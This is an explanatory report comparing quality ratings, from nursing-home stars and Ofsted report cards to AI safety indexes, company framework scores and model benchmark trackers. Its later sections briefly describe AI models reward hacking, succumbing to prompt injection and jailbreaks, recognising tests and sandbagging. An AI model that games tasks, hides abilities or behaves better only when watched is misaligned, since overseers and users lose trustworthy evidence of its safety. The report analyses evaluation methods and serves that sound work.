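"At least" is also too strong, because nobody caught these homes falsifying anything, and some may have improved in ways the model did not capture. The study gives good reason to distrust self-reported stars, but it does not establish how many homes cheated.

CMS now takes staffing figures from payroll records, which are harder to fake than a number on a form. This directly addresses one of the two sources of grade inflation, but homes still report much of the clinical data themselves.

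CMS periodically raises the cut-offs, but this doesn't make the data more accurate. If some homes inflate their figures, the cut-offs rise and a home that reports accurately can lose a star. Han told Florida Atlantic University that the system needs effective audits. The study could help auditors choose which homes to check first, since large homes and for-profit homes were the most likely to be flagged.

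The English health service had similar trouble when it gave hospitals and ambulance services star ratings. An ambulance service could meet the eight-minute target by changing a recorded time from eight minutes and five seconds to seven minutes and 55 seconds, and some services did alter their records. Hospitals that manipulated their waiting times probably exaggerated a real improvement, since the unpublished figures fell too. Checking a published figure against one that managers have less reason to alter is a useful safeguard, though it requires a second set of records.

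### Why England dropped its one-word school grades

Ofsted, which inspects schools in England, used to give each school one overall grade: outstanding, good, requires improvement or inadequate. Ruth Perry was head of a Berkshire primary school graded outstanding. After an inspection, Ofsted downgraded it to inadequate because of concerns about safeguarding, the protection of pupils from harm. Perry took her own life, and a coroner later ruled that the inspection had contributed to her death. Ofsted scrapped the single-word judgements in 2024 amid criticism after her death, according to The Independent's *Ofsted school inspection shake-up will include one major change*.

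A serious safeguarding failure could bring down a school's overall grade however good its teaching was. This works like using the lowest score as the overall score, which is a defensible way to treat a danger to children. But people who saw only the word "inadequate" could not tell whether a school had one serious fault or was failing at everything. The grade was also a public judgement on the head, whom everyone in the area could identify.

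In an Ofsted press release, chief inspector Martyn Oliver has since criticised the "blunt one-word judgement casting its shadow over the detail". According to Ofsted (2025), parents and professionals had asked for a change during an earlier consultation, and parents wanted clear grades for each area of a school's work.

Another weakness of the old grade was that a parent choosing between two local schools would often have found the same grade for both. When Ofsted dropped it in September 2024, 91 per cent of schools were rated good or outstanding, according to Chantler-Hicks in *Ofsted chief criticised over inspection framework comparison*. Diners in San Diego similarly see an A almost everywhere.

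Some critics of the change think that readers need an overall verdict. Adrian Lyons, a former inspector, read some of the first reports without one and could not reconcile the parts. In *Our game of guess the grade was more baffling than we hoped*, he describes a school with "strong" achievement but teaching only at the "expected standard", and asks how mediocre teaching could produce such good results. Parents with less experience of inspection reports will probably find this even harder.

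Others doubt that the overall grade has gone in practice. David Scott, a retired headteacher, points out in *First report cards show Ofsted still requires improvement* that anyone can tell from the separate grades how a school did overall. Ofsted also lets schools promote their results however they wish. If they behave like the business schools that Luca and Smith studied, they will choose whichever grades make them look good.

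### The new report cards

For about a year, Ofsted inspectors gave schools separate grades on the old scale but no overall grade. The separate grades often added little detail. Schools Week's *More schools get positive Ofsted scores after headline grades ditched* reports that in 1,218 inspections over three months, 62 per cent of schools got the same grade for all four main judgements.

In November 2025 Ofsted introduced colour-coded report cards. A school now gets a grade in each of six areas, with extra grades for early years and sixth forms. The five possible grades are urgent improvement, needs attention, expected standard, strong standard and exceptional. Inspectors judge safeguarding separately, as met or not met.

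Ofsted's *State-funded schools inspections and outcomes as at 31 March 2026* (2026) gives the first official figures, which cover 921 full inspections. This time 73 per cent of schools got a mixture of grades. Some of that increase would have happened anyway, since six grades on a five-point scale are less likely to match than four grades on a four-point scale. But the cards do separate strengths from weaknesses. For personal development and wellbeing, 95 per cent of schools reached at least the expected standard, compared with 70 per cent for pupils' achievement.

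These schools were about 4 per cent of the total, and 125 of them had volunteered, so the figures do not describe English schools in general. They also can't show whether schools are getting better or worse. Oliver told a headteachers' conference that more schools were getting "needs attention" than used to get "requires improvement" because Ofsted was raising standards. But Ofsted had repeatedly told people not to compare the two scales, and the heads' union NAHT criticised Oliver for comparing them. As with Louisville's restaurants, moving a cut-off can change grades even if nothing else changes.

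The new system has more cut-offs than the old one, and some are strict. Andrew Rigby, a director of a group of schools, reports in *What we learned from four Ofsted report card inspections* that schools have met every requirement for "strong" except one and been graded "expected". A minimum rule that once applied to the whole school now applies within each area. Such a school knows which requirement to work on, but it has no similar incentive to improve on the others.

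Combining measures can also hide detail. Ofsted gives one grade for both attendance and behaviour. Newman, who speaks for the inspectors' union, says in *I represent hundreds of Ofsted inspectors* that schools where behaviour has improved but attendance is poor get no recognition for their progress. He also worries that parents will read "expected" as faint praise, although Ofsted means it as a high standard.

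A longer report does not always tell people more. *Alarm over ‘generic’ wording in 12 Ofsted report cards* (Chantler-Hicks, 2026) reports that a former inspector found the same 71-word paragraph of recommended next steps in the cards of 12 of the 103 schools graded by then. The 12 included primary, secondary and special schools. Ofsted replied that its advice drew on the criteria for the top grade because all 12 had done well in every area, but it promised more specific wording.

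### Have the cards reduced the harm?

Before the cards came in, Sinead McBrearty, who runs a charity for education staff, warned in an independent review that they would make school leaders more anxious. NAHT tried to stop the new grading system in court and lost.

Ofsted then commissioned IFF Research to survey schools, nurseries and colleges inspected between January and April 2026. Ofsted (2026) presented the interim results as good news. Of those surveyed, 81 per cent agreed that their report card accurately described what it was like to be a pupil or child there, and 48 per cent thought the benefits of inspection outweighed the negatives, while 31 per cent did not. The trade press article *Nine in 10 schools report negative Ofsted wellbeing impact* (Chantler-Hicks, 2026) led with a different finding from the same research, that almost nine in ten schools reported a negative effect on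 staff wellbeing. In nearly half of schools, the harm amounted to "a fair amount" or "a lot".

Heads can find an inspection fair and still suffer from it, so these results don't conflict. The survey covered only places inspected under the new system, so it cannot show whether inspections have become less stressful. It also recorded opinions, not whether pupils were safer or learned more. IFF's full report is due in 2027.

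Separate grades may not reduce the stress much while so much still depends on them. A single "urgent improvement" grade could put a school in a formal category of concern, and 4 per cent of inspected schools were placed in one. Return visits could help more, because inspectors can now raise the grade of a weak area when they check on it again. A school that fixes a problem may then not have to keep the old grade until its next full inspection. These visits had not started by the end of March 2026.

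The cards have also revived an old argument about fairness. In *What can we learn from the first year of Ofsted report cards?*, Chantler-Hicks (2026) reports an analysis of more than 3,000 first-year inspections, which found that schools with more disadvantaged pupils were more likely to be marked down. Unions object that Ofsted penalises schools in poor areas by comparing them with national averages for achievement and attendance. Oliver replies that making allowances would mean accepting low expectations for the children who most need good schools.

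Both sides have a point, because they want the grade to measure different things. A parent may want to know how well pupils do, but judging the staff fairly means allowing for how well those pupils were doing when they arrived. New York's heart surgery reports met both needs by giving raw and risk-adjusted death rates. A school grade without such an adjustment could also make heads wary of admitting pupils likely to lower it.

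### Hospital league tables return

In September 2025, while Ofsted was moving away from a single verdict, NHS England began publishing quarterly league tables of hospital trusts. It ranks each trust on one composite score and puts it in one of four main segments. Trusts at the top get more freedom, much as three-star trusts did in the 2000s.

The tables measure finances as well as care. A trust in deficit cannot be placed above the third segment, however well it treats its patients. This gives managers a strong reason to avoid a deficit, and it means that a small change in a trust's finances can make a big difference to its position. A trust with good care and a small deficit could rise harmlessly by cutting wasteful spending, but it could also rise by leaving nursing posts empty and making its wards less safe.

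## What safety grades exist for AI developers and models?

Some AI safety ratings grade a developer's practices, such as how it tests its models and who can stop a release. Others grade how a model behaves when researchers test it. The difference is similar to that between an NHS league table's ranking of a whole hospital trust and the risk of a single operation. Neither kind of grade can replace the other, because a careful developer can release a model with a serious flaw and a careless one can release a model that does well in tests.

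### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, has graded AI companies since November 2024. It published the fourth edition of its *AI Safety Index* (2026) in July. In early December 2026 its home page still listed that edition as a recent project, so a winter edition had probably not yet appeared.

The index covers nine companies, chosen mainly because they make the most capable models. The institute also wanted at least one from each of North America, Europe and Asia. Its staff collect evidence on 37 indicators in six domains.

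| Domain | Indicators | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | 6 | Tests for dangerous abilities, access for outside testers before release |
| Current harms | 9 | Results on safety benchmarks, response to serious incidents |
| Safety frameworks | 4 | Danger thresholds, who has the authority to act on them |
| Existential safety | 4 | Plans for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities |
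| Governance and accountability | 4 | Company structure, protection for whistleblowers |
| Information sharing | 10 | Publishing the standing instructions given to a model, reporting incidents to governments |

A *benchmark* is a standard set of test questions or tasks. A *safety framework* is a company's published policy for finding and controlling the most serious risks from its models.

For the July edition, the staff used evidence available up to 3 June, including system cards, research papers, benchmark results and news reports. They also sent 35 questions to each of the nine companies, and five replied. The institute cannot check most of what companies claim and has to assume that official reports are truthful. It also admits that a company with poor practices is hard to tell apart from one that keeps good practices secret.

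Seven professors and governance specialists then read the evidence and gave each company letter grades by domain. Not every reviewer graded every domain, and each decided how much weight to give the indicators within a domain. The institute converted the grades to numbers on the scale American universities use, from 4.3 for an A+ to 0 for an F. It averaged the reviewers' grades within each domain, then averaged the six domain scores to get an overall score.

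The table compares the July results with those in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), from the previous December.

| Company | December 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.67 (C+) | 2.66 (C+) |
| OpenAI | 2.31 (C+) | 2.28 (C) |
| Google DeepMind | 2.08 (C) | 2.01 (C) |
| Meta | 1.10 (D) | 1.32 (D+) |
| Z.ai | 1.12 (D) | 0.88 (D−) |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.98 (D−) | 0.87 (D−) |
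| xAI | 1.17 (D) | 0.65 (F) |
| DeepSeek | 1.02 (D) | 0.47 (F) |
| Mistral | – | 0.33 (F) |

Seven of the eight companies graded in both editions scored lower in July. Some probably got worse, since reviewers criticised Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta for weakening earlier promises to pause development if a model became too dangerous. But the institute also changed the test, adding indicators on serious incidents and military use of AI, and a new reviewer joined the panel.

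xAI's fall is particularly hard to interpret. It did not return the survey, for the first time since the index began, and answering the survey is itself one of the indicators. Its grade dropped from D to F for governance and from C to D for information sharing, the two domains where missing answers probably matter most. (Sixteen of the survey questions are about whistleblowing.) The reviewers had more substantial complaints too, including reports that xAI's chatbot Grok had generated sexual images of children on a large scale. However, xAI had already received an F for current harms in December, so those reports don't explain much of the change.

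### Two hundredths of a point

On the institute's scale, a B− is worth 2.7, a C+ 2.3 and a C 2.0. The published grades fit only one rule, that a company must reach the full value of a letter to receive it. Anthropic therefore missed a B− by 0.04 and OpenAI missed a C+ by 0.02. OpenAI had received a C+ in December with a score 0.03 higher. In one passage, the institute itself mistakenly describes OpenAI's 2.28 as a C+.

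Five of the nine companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, scored within 0.05 of a grade cut-off. Google DeepMind was 0.01 above the cut-off for a C, Meta was 0.02 above the cut-off for a D+, and xAI was 0.05 below the cut-off for a D−.

If the Future of Life Institute had instead given each company the letter nearest its score, six of the nine would have received a higher grade. Anthropic would have received a B− and OpenAI a C+, and only Mistral would have failed. The institute also describes a coarser scale, without pluses or minuses, on its website. If it had used the scores on that scale as the minimum for each letter, five companies would have failed. So one, three or five companies could have failed, depending on how the institute converted scores to letters, a choice unrelated to safety.

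The reviewers' judgements are not precise enough to support such fine distinctions either. If all seven reviewers had graded OpenAI in all six domains, raising any three of the 42 grades by one step, such as from C to C+, would have given it an overall C+. The actual number of grades was smaller, so each one counted for more. The institute keeps individual grades confidential, so outsiders can't tell how much the reviewers disagreed or calculate a margin of error.

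### What the average hides

Anthropic's overall grade stayed at C+ between the two editions and its score hardly moved, but its grades changed in all six domains. Risk assessment fell from B to C+ and information sharing from A− to B+, while the other four grades rose.

Even a grade for a single domain can hide disagreement about what matters. Anthropic's grade for its safety framework rose from C+ to B−, although the company had replaced a promise to pause on its own with one that depends on what competitors do. One reviewer thought this retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". But the panel found the framework more detailed than any other, and the detail seems to have outweighed the weaker promise.

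The overall score is an ordinary average, so Anthropic's B+ for information sharing partly offset its D+ for existential safety. Yet publishing a model's instructions does little to keep a more powerful model under control. No company scored above a D+ for existential safety. If each company's overall grade had been its lowest domain grade, Anthropic and OpenAI would have received a D+, Google DeepMind a D and the other six an F.

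Averaging the six domains makes sense if each is a sign of how seriously a company takes safety, but less sense if a company needs all six to prevent a disaster, which seems closer to the truth for existential safety.

Some indicators also measure whether a company agrees with a policy. One records whether the company has endorsed an October 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe. A company could reject that policy and still be careful with its own models.

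### Marks for written promises

Another non-profit, SaferAI, rates only what companies promise in their safety frameworks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the frameworks of 12 companies against 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power.

For example, one criterion is whether a company has stated the greatest risk it will accept. The company could state this as an amount of economic damage from cyberattacks or a number of deaths from biological weapons. The researchers choose from seven marks, including 0 per cent if the company's framework does not mention the subject, 50 per cent for a reasonable treatment with important gaps and 100 per cent for an exemplary one. They give higher marks for firm promises ("we will") than for vague ones ("we may consider").

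The researchers weight the criteria by importance and combine them into four equally weighted groups. Anthropic scored highest, with an average of about 34 per cent: 26 per cent for identifying risks, 21 per cent for analysing them, 41 per cent for treating them and 49 per cent for governance. OpenAI came second with 33 per cent, the Abu Dhabi company G42 third with 24 per cent, and Cohere last with 8 per cent. The researchers disclose that SaferAI had helped to write G42's framework.

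A company that copied the best existing promise on every criterion would score 54 per cent, three times the median of 18 per cent. Companies could therefore score much higher without devising new promises. A manager can look up the company's mark on each criterion, with the reasons for it and suggestions for improvement.

A good score does not mean that a company keeps its promises. xAI released its Grok 4 model without a system card, despite having promised to share test results. A company could also earn a high mark for setting a danger threshold that is too high to catch anything, because the criteria cover whether a promise exists, not whether it is strict enough.

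The Foundation Model Transparency Index, from researchers at Stanford University, scores developers on how much they disclose about their models, including the data and computing power used to build them. The index could help an outside expert investigate a company's safety, but it should not stand in for a safety grade, because a company can be open about a dangerous model.

### Is Google DeepMind safer than Meta?

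Raters disagree about how Meta compares with Google DeepMind. SaferAI gave Meta 21 per cent and Google DeepMind 20 per cent. AI Lab Watch, a website that rates companies' efforts to prevent catastrophes, gave Google DeepMind 20 per cent and Meta only 5 per cent, according to Stelling and colleagues. The AI Safety Index also puts Google DeepMind well ahead of Meta.

The raters disagree mostly because they measure different things. Meta's framework describes in more detail how a disaster might unfold and how the company would monitor models after release, while Google DeepMind's uses more phrases such as "if deemed necessary". AI Lab Watch and the AI Safety Index also count other things, such as safety research and system cards, and Google DeepMind does better than Meta on these.

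The next table shows the five companies that both SaferAI and the AI Safety Index rated.

| Company | SaferAI, framework only | AI Safety Index, safety frameworks | AI Safety Index, overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | B− | C+ |
| OpenAI | 33% | C+ | C |
| Meta | 21% | C− | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | C | C |
| xAI | 16% | D | F |

The two middle columns should be easiest to compare, because the institute uses SaferAI's indicators and some of its evidence in the safety frameworks domain. Yet the institute's reviewers placed Google DeepMind slightly above Meta, while SaferAI placed Meta higher. The reviewers may have judged the same promises differently, or the promises may have changed, since both companies have published newer frameworks. SaferAI's scores for the two companies differed by less than one percentage point before rounding, so a small change could reverse their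 order.

Both raters put Anthropic first, OpenAI second and xAI last of the five. Their agreement is some evidence for this ranking, but weaker evidence than two independent ratings would be, because the institute borrows so much from SaferAI.

The marks also look very different in absolute terms. In an American school, 34 per cent would normally be a fail and a B− would be fairly good. SaferAI compares AI companies with industries that have had decades to develop safety rules, and it chose a standard that no AI company is close to meeting. The institute's reviewers also use absolute standards, but they interpret them for themselves. A customer who saw either mark without this explanation could easily misread it.

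Researchers proposed simpler schemes for grading safety frameworks in 2024. Alaga and colleagues suggested that assessors give each framework a grade from A to F on seven criteria, and Titus suggested nine broad criteria, including clarity and robustness. Stelling and colleagues object that a company cannot work out what to do from a word like "robustness". They expect frameworks that do well on their 65 criteria to do well on the simpler ones too, so a publisher could print a few grades and keep the long list as supporting detail.

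Mistral has a different objection. It told the news agency AFP that the AI Safety Index does not suit its way of developing models, according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*. Mistral makes open models, which anyone can download and modify. One indicator measures how well a company stops users from removing safety features through further training, which is much harder when people run the model on their own computers. But a company that makes open models can still publish a safety framework, which Mistral promised to do at a summit in Seoul in 2024 and hasn't done.

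### Ratings of models

The Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, introduced an AI Dashboard in late 2025 and described it in its *AI Safety Newsletter #66*. The dashboard ranks models on a risk index, with lower scores being better. The Future of Life Institute uses benchmarks from the dashboard, and says they test whether a model resists misuse, refuses the right requests, stays honest under pressure, behaves ethically and is appropriately confident.

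Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest score on the risk index at the time, and the AI Safety Newsletter called it the safest leading model. Google's Gemini 3 Pro ranked ninth. The newsletter also reported that Opus 4.5 was somewhat vulnerable to *jailbreaks* (prompts designed to get round a model's safeguards) and had shown a tendency towards dishonesty. "Safest" meant only that it was safer than its rivals, but a reader could take the word as a promise that the model was safe.

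AILuminate, from the industry consortium MLCommons, grades chatbots from Poor to Excellent. Each chatbot answers prompts about hazards such as violent crime and self-harm, and its grade depends largely on how its share of unsafe answers compares with a reference system's.

This makes the choice of reference system important. If the reference gives unsafe answers to 2 per cent of prompts, a chatbot that does the same has matched it, but a school might consider 2 per cent far too many. If MLCommons switched to a safer reference, the same chatbot could get a lower grade without having changed.

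Gray Swan, an AI safety start-up, publishes a tracker that is closer to a detailed report than to a summary grade. It launched in December 2026 and covers 17 separate benchmarks, according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*. One benchmark measures *reward hacking*, in which a model exploits a loophole to score well without really completing a task. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did this 0.8 per cent of the time and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash 62.8 per cent. Another measures *prompt injection*, in which an attacker hides instructions in a document or web page that the model reads. Within 15 attempts, attackers succeeded 2.3 per cent of the time against Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 94.3 per cent of the time against an open model from Nvidia.

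Different models lead the two benchmarks. Gemini 4 Argon was best at resisting prompt injection, but OpenAI and Anthropic models took the top seven places on reward hacking, so it ranked eighth at best there. Google's models also differ enough from one another that the company's C in the AI Safety Index would be a poor guide to any one of them.

Gray Swan says it pays for its public tests itself and controls what it publishes, but it has also developed 12 new benchmarks with Nvidia. The poor result for Nvidia's model is weak evidence that Gray Swan is independent.

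### Would one score for each model help?

A single score would make comparison much easier for non-experts. SaferAI's reasons and suggestions for 12 companies run to more than 100,000 words, and few business customers will read them. Someone choosing a chatbot for a small firm would also struggle to weigh 17 benchmarks, especially if a different model scores best on each.

A score is easy for journalists to report too. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) gave the letter grades of the top three companies in a single sentence. But a grade isn't necessary for press coverage, since TechCrunch reported on Gray Swan's tracker without one. Coverage of grades can still be inaccurate. The AFP story swapped two companies' places in the AI Safety Index, putting DeepSeek fifth and Z.ai eighth.

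The most serious objection to averaging is that it can rank two models in the wrong order when some failures do far more harm than others. Suppose model P reveals private data in 1 per cent of privacy tests and gives useful instructions for a weapon in 5 per cent of weapons tests, while model Q fails 4 per cent of both. P has the better average failure rate, at 3 per cent against 4 per cent. Now suppose that one weapons failure does as much harm as 100 privacy failures, and that users make both kinds of request equally often. Over 100 requests of each kind, P does as much harm as 501 privacy failures (1 + 500) and Q as much as 404 (4 + 400), so Q does about a fifth less harm despite its worse average.

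A publisher could give weapons tests more weight, but nobody knows the right weight for a disaster that has not happened. A safer method would apply a minimum rule to the catastrophic hazards, with enough test prompts that a model rarely fails by bad luck, and average only the less serious hazards.

Customers also face different hazards. A company whose AI agent reads emails from strangers should worry most about prompt injection, while a company that uses a model to write software may care more about reward hacking. Separate grades for a few common uses could suit both companies better than one overall grade, although customers would have to know which grade to look up.

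### Better models and better scores

Some safety tests partly measure general ability. A more capable model may give fewer false answers because it knows more, or follow a safety rule better because it understands long instructions. Its safety score then rises without any work on safety. Users who want fewer false answers still benefit, but the higher score is misleading when the publisher presents it as evidence that the model is less likely to cause a catastrophe, because greater ability can make a model more dangerous.

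Two models that each refuse 99 per cent of requests to help with a cyberattack would get the same grade for refusing, even if one enabled far more successful attacks. If 10,000 criminals ask each model, 100 get help from each. If 1 per cent of those attacks succeed with the weaker model and 50 per cent with the stronger one, the weaker model has helped with one successful attack and the stronger with 50.

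Anthropic has the best overall grade in the index, but that grade describes its practices and doesn't mean that its models could do less damage than those of a company with a lower grade. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic's Mythos found thousands of previously unknown software flaws and wrote working attacks for them, in some cases for less than $50 a run.

A publisher could deal with this by reporting, for each hazard, both how much harm the model could help someone do if its safeguards failed and how often they fail. The publisher could then require stronger safeguards for more capable models, which is roughly what safety frameworks are supposed to do.

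### When a model knows it is being tested

An AI model, unlike a car in a crash test, might behave differently because it is being tested. The AI Safety Newsletter reports that Anthropic's own tests of Claude Opus 4.5, the model at the top of the dashboard's safety ranking, found "evaluation awareness", a tendency to recognise tests. A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would with real users, or it may hide an ability that would cause its developer to restrict it, which researchers call *sandbagging*. Opus 4.5's test awareness makes the ranking harder to trust, though it doesn't show that the ranking was wrong.

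Detailed reports have this problem too, because 17 separate results can be as misleading as one if the model recognised the tests and behaved differently in all of them. But a detailed report at least has room to describe the problem. A letter grade can reflect it only if the publisher withholds or lowers the grade when there are signs that the model recognised the tests.

Testers can keep their tasks secret and make them look more like real work. They can also check test results against what happens after release, much as researchers compared English hospitals' published waiting times with unpublished figures. The AI Safety Index partly does this by counting serious incidents along with benchmark scores. But popular products have more users and attract more journalists, so they will tend to have more reported incidents even if they are no more dangerous.

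### Grades that go out of date

A family can still learn something from last year's nursing home inspection because homes change slowly. AI companies replace their models and policies much faster, so their grades go out of date sooner. SaferAI gave 34 per cent to a version of Anthropic's framework from May 2025, but Anthropic rewrote those promises when it replaced the framework in February 2026. SaferAI had updated its ratings by July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute. Claude Opus 4.5 ranked as the safest model on the dashboard in late 2025, and a year later Gray Swan was testing a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5.

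Grades for companies stay relevant longer than grades for models, because a company's habits and governance usually last longer than any one release. This is a reason to have both, since a customer could use the company grade to judge a new model until somebody has tested it. The differences between Google's models suggest that this judgement would be a rough guess.

A publisher could also attach each grade to a named version of a model and withdraw the grade when the developer changes that version. The publisher would then have to test new versions about as quickly as developers release them. Automated benchmarks might keep up, but a panel of seven experts who grade companies twice a year could not.

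## Have AI safety grades changed what developers and users do?

A company grade published twice a year is too slow to help someone choose between new models, but it could still change how the company behaves. No study appears to have isolated the effect of an AI safety grade on developers or users. The evidence comes from comparing successive editions of the grades, from their publishers' claims and from surveys of buyers. Companies have disclosed more when asked specific questions for an index. It is much less clear that grades have made companies act more safely, and there is hardly any sign that buyers use the grades.

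A rigorous study would be difficult because the AI Safety Index covers nine companies and grades them all on the same day, whereas Perraillon and colleagues had thousands of nursing homes to compare. Researchers might do better to check whether each company discloses more about the topics an index scores than about similar topics the index leaves out.

### Information that companies published for an index

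The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores companies on 100 indicators, giving one point for each kind of information a company makes public. In October 2023 its researchers scored ten companies on what was already public, and the average was 37. For the next edition, in May 2024, they asked companies to write their own reports. Fourteen did, and the average rose to 58. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) reports that these companies published new information on an average of 16.6 indicators. Several revealed for the first time how much computing power they had used to train their main models.

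The companies wrote these reports for the index, so the index almost certainly caused them to release the information when they did. This is the most direct evidence that an AI rating has changed what developers do, though the change was in openness, not safety.

The 2025 edition gives another sign that scoring influences companies. Before publication, the researchers sent each company its provisional scores and the reasons for them. Companies then clarified, corrected or added to their answers on about 19 indicators each, and the average score rose by almost 10 points. Some of that rise came only from correcting things the researchers had missed. The companies also saw 100 separate verdicts, so the response can't be credited to the total score. A detailed list of gaps that was due to be published might have worked just as well.

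One of the new disclosures concerned how companies protect their models' *weights*, the numbers a thief would need to run a copy of the model. Sixteen companies had promised the White House that they would protect weights, but earlier research cited by Wan and colleagues found that 11 of them had published nothing about this by the end of 2024. In the 2025 index, 8 of 13 companies described their protections, and the researchers say the index prompted some of them to do so. The improvement is hard to measure because the two groups of companies are different, and describing protections doesn't show that they are strong.

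IBM scored 95 in 2025, the highest score in the index's history. Almost all of its answers followed the format of sample answers from the researchers. This resembles teaching to the test, but it is fairly harmless because a company that copies the format still has to supply the facts.

### A fall from 58 to 40

In 2025 the average score dropped to about 40, but the researchers had also changed the index, so the drop doesn't by itself show that companies became less open. Of the 100 indicators, 55 were new, 36 were altered and only 9 stayed the same. Some became stricter. A company could once earn a point for almost any description of what its model could do, but now it had to list the abilities it had specifically trained for. The researchers also added companies such as xAI and DeepSeek. Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026) put the fall in its headline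 and the warning about changed criteria near the end, where fewer readers probably saw it.

The table shows the scores of five large companies that appeared in all three editions.

| Company | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 36 | 51 | 46 |
| Google | 40 | 47 | 41 |
| Amazon | 12 | 41 | 39 |
| OpenAI | 48 | 49 | 35 |
| Meta | 54 | 60 | 31 |

Part of the decline was real. In 2024 OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its supplier of computing power, but in 2025 it did not name a supplier. AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer whose score had risen from 25 to 66 since 2023, stopped disclosing how much text it had used for training. Meta did not publish a technical report for its Llama 4 model. Even if the index influenced these companies in 2024, it did not stop them from withholding information a year later.

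Many companies also stopped cooperating. Only 7 wrote their own reports in 2025, half as many as the year before. Apple, Microsoft and Nvidia were among those that declined to take part, and one company said its team was too busy. The researchers still scored six companies using public sources.

Companies that wrote their own reports scored about twice as high as those that did not. They were probably more open to begin with, since they also did somewhat better on six indicators that anyone could check. But writing a report surely helped too, because it let a company disclose things the researchers could never have found. If companies lost customers or staff over low scores, more of them would presumably have written reports.

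Wan and colleagues noticed that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all ranked between fourth and eighth. They suggest that big companies want to avoid a very low rank but see little to gain from a high one. This would fit the earlier argument about cut-offs, with the only cut-off that matters being whether a rank is embarrassing. But it is a guess about motives based on one year's ranking.

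### The AI Safety Index and promises to pause

Meta, the only company whose AI Safety Index score rose in July 2026, moved from sixth place to fourth. It had published a more detailed safety framework, and the Future of Life Institute also credited it with more testing and with rewards for people who find flaws that could lead to catastrophe. The institute uses the index to ask for these kinds of improvement. However, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI also updated their frameworks as legal deadlines, which the institute mentions, approached in the United States and Europe. The law is therefore at least as good an explanation for Meta's improvements as the grade.

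The index has led companies to disclose some information. In the institute's press release *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments*, Cumming (2025) announced that five companies had taken part in the survey "for the first time". They can't all have been new, because the institute later said that xAI had never failed to answer before July 2026. Five companies answered again that July, without xAI, so at least one must have joined. The institute published their answers in full, including details of whistleblowing policies that some companies had not made public elsewhere.

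Max Tegmark, who chairs the institute, told Axios that the survey was "already having an impact in internal discussions". He took the number of replies as a sign that companies care. He may know this from talking to them, but he has an interest in the index succeeding, and the article quotes no company saying that the index led to a change.

The weakening of companies' promises to pause development is stronger evidence that the grades have limited power. By July 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped commitments to stop development if their models became too dangerous. The index treats such commitments as important, and its reviewers criticised all four companies. But Anthropic's grade for its safety framework rose in the same edition, because the panel liked the detail in the rest of the framework. A company that expects its grade to rise anyway has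 little reason to keep an expensive promise for the sake of that grade.

Competition probably mattered much more than the grades. One reviewer objected that companies no longer had to apply their rules strictly if competitors did not apply similar ones. A company could lose its lead by pausing alone, but it loses very little by keeping a C+. The companies might have retreated further without the index, but nobody can observe that.

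Companies can also change a framework without announcing it, which is the subject of *Silent Revision* (2026). A panel that reads the documents twice a year could miss such a change unless someone compares the old and new versions.

Lawsuits and staff also put pressure on companies. In December 2025 the index's reviewers urged OpenAI to do more to prevent psychosis and suicide among its users. If OpenAI has since done so, lawsuits by families over deaths are a simpler explanation than the grade. By then OpenAI had already published a system card addendum on sensitive conversations, which Wan and colleagues cite. At Google DeepMind, neither employees' objections to military contracts nor the company's place in the index prevented it from reversing an earlier ban on military use, as several other companies did.

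### What do buyers look at?

Business customers could benefit from a summary grade. In a survey reported by Fortune (2026), a third of buyers said their main obstacle was that they lacked the capacity to research and test new AI tools. They complained of too many products with similar marketing, and 69 per cent of the tools they named came up only once. Families faced a similar problem when CMS gave them 19 measures for every nursing home.

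Few buyers seem to read the detailed reports. In March 2026 the British trade association techUK held a half-day workshop for suppliers, purchasing staff, lawyers and others. According to techUK's *Lessons from the AI procurement frontline* (2026), buyers rarely ask for model cards, which are similar to system cards, mainly because most purchasing staff do not know how to interpret them. One workshop is weak evidence, but it is consistent with the nursing-home experience.

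The same buyers might not use a grade, however. Morning Consult's *The State of Enterprise AI* (2026) surveyed 3,003 American managers with a say in business decisions and found that their choices centred on accuracy, security and compliance. The AI Safety Index barely covers accuracy, and it gives plans for controlling superhuman AI as much weight as current harms. A manager who wants to know whether a system will leak customers' data may reasonably ignore it. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* also cautions business readers that the grades don't come from an audit.

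There is indirect evidence that business customers can influence disclosure. The three highest scorers in the 2025 Transparency Index, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, all sell mainly to businesses. Wan and colleagues suggest that such customers ask for more information because they take on some of a model's risks when they build it into their own products. But Amazon, which Wan and colleagues put in the same category, scored only 39. And if customers want this information, they may ask the supplier for it without looking at the index.

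There seems to be little evidence on whether grades have influenced insurers, investors or public purchasers. Insurers would be especially worth studying, because they could charge more to cover a company that uses a badly graded model. The grade would then cost the company money even if its managers had never heard of it.

An experiment with 2,610 people gives some idea of how consumers might react to a label. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) tested labels on a *sycophantic* AI system, one that tells users what they want to hear. One group saw no label. The others saw either a notice that the system was AI, a warning that it was sycophantic, or the same warning with a description of the possible effects.

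The plain AI notice made no detectable difference. The sycophancy warning slightly reduced people's trust in the system's morals, by 0.18 standard deviations, and their stated likelihood of using it again, by 0.15. A drop of 0.15 would move someone from the middle of the group to about the 44th percentile on wanting to return. The warnings had only a limited effect on how far people followed the system's advice.

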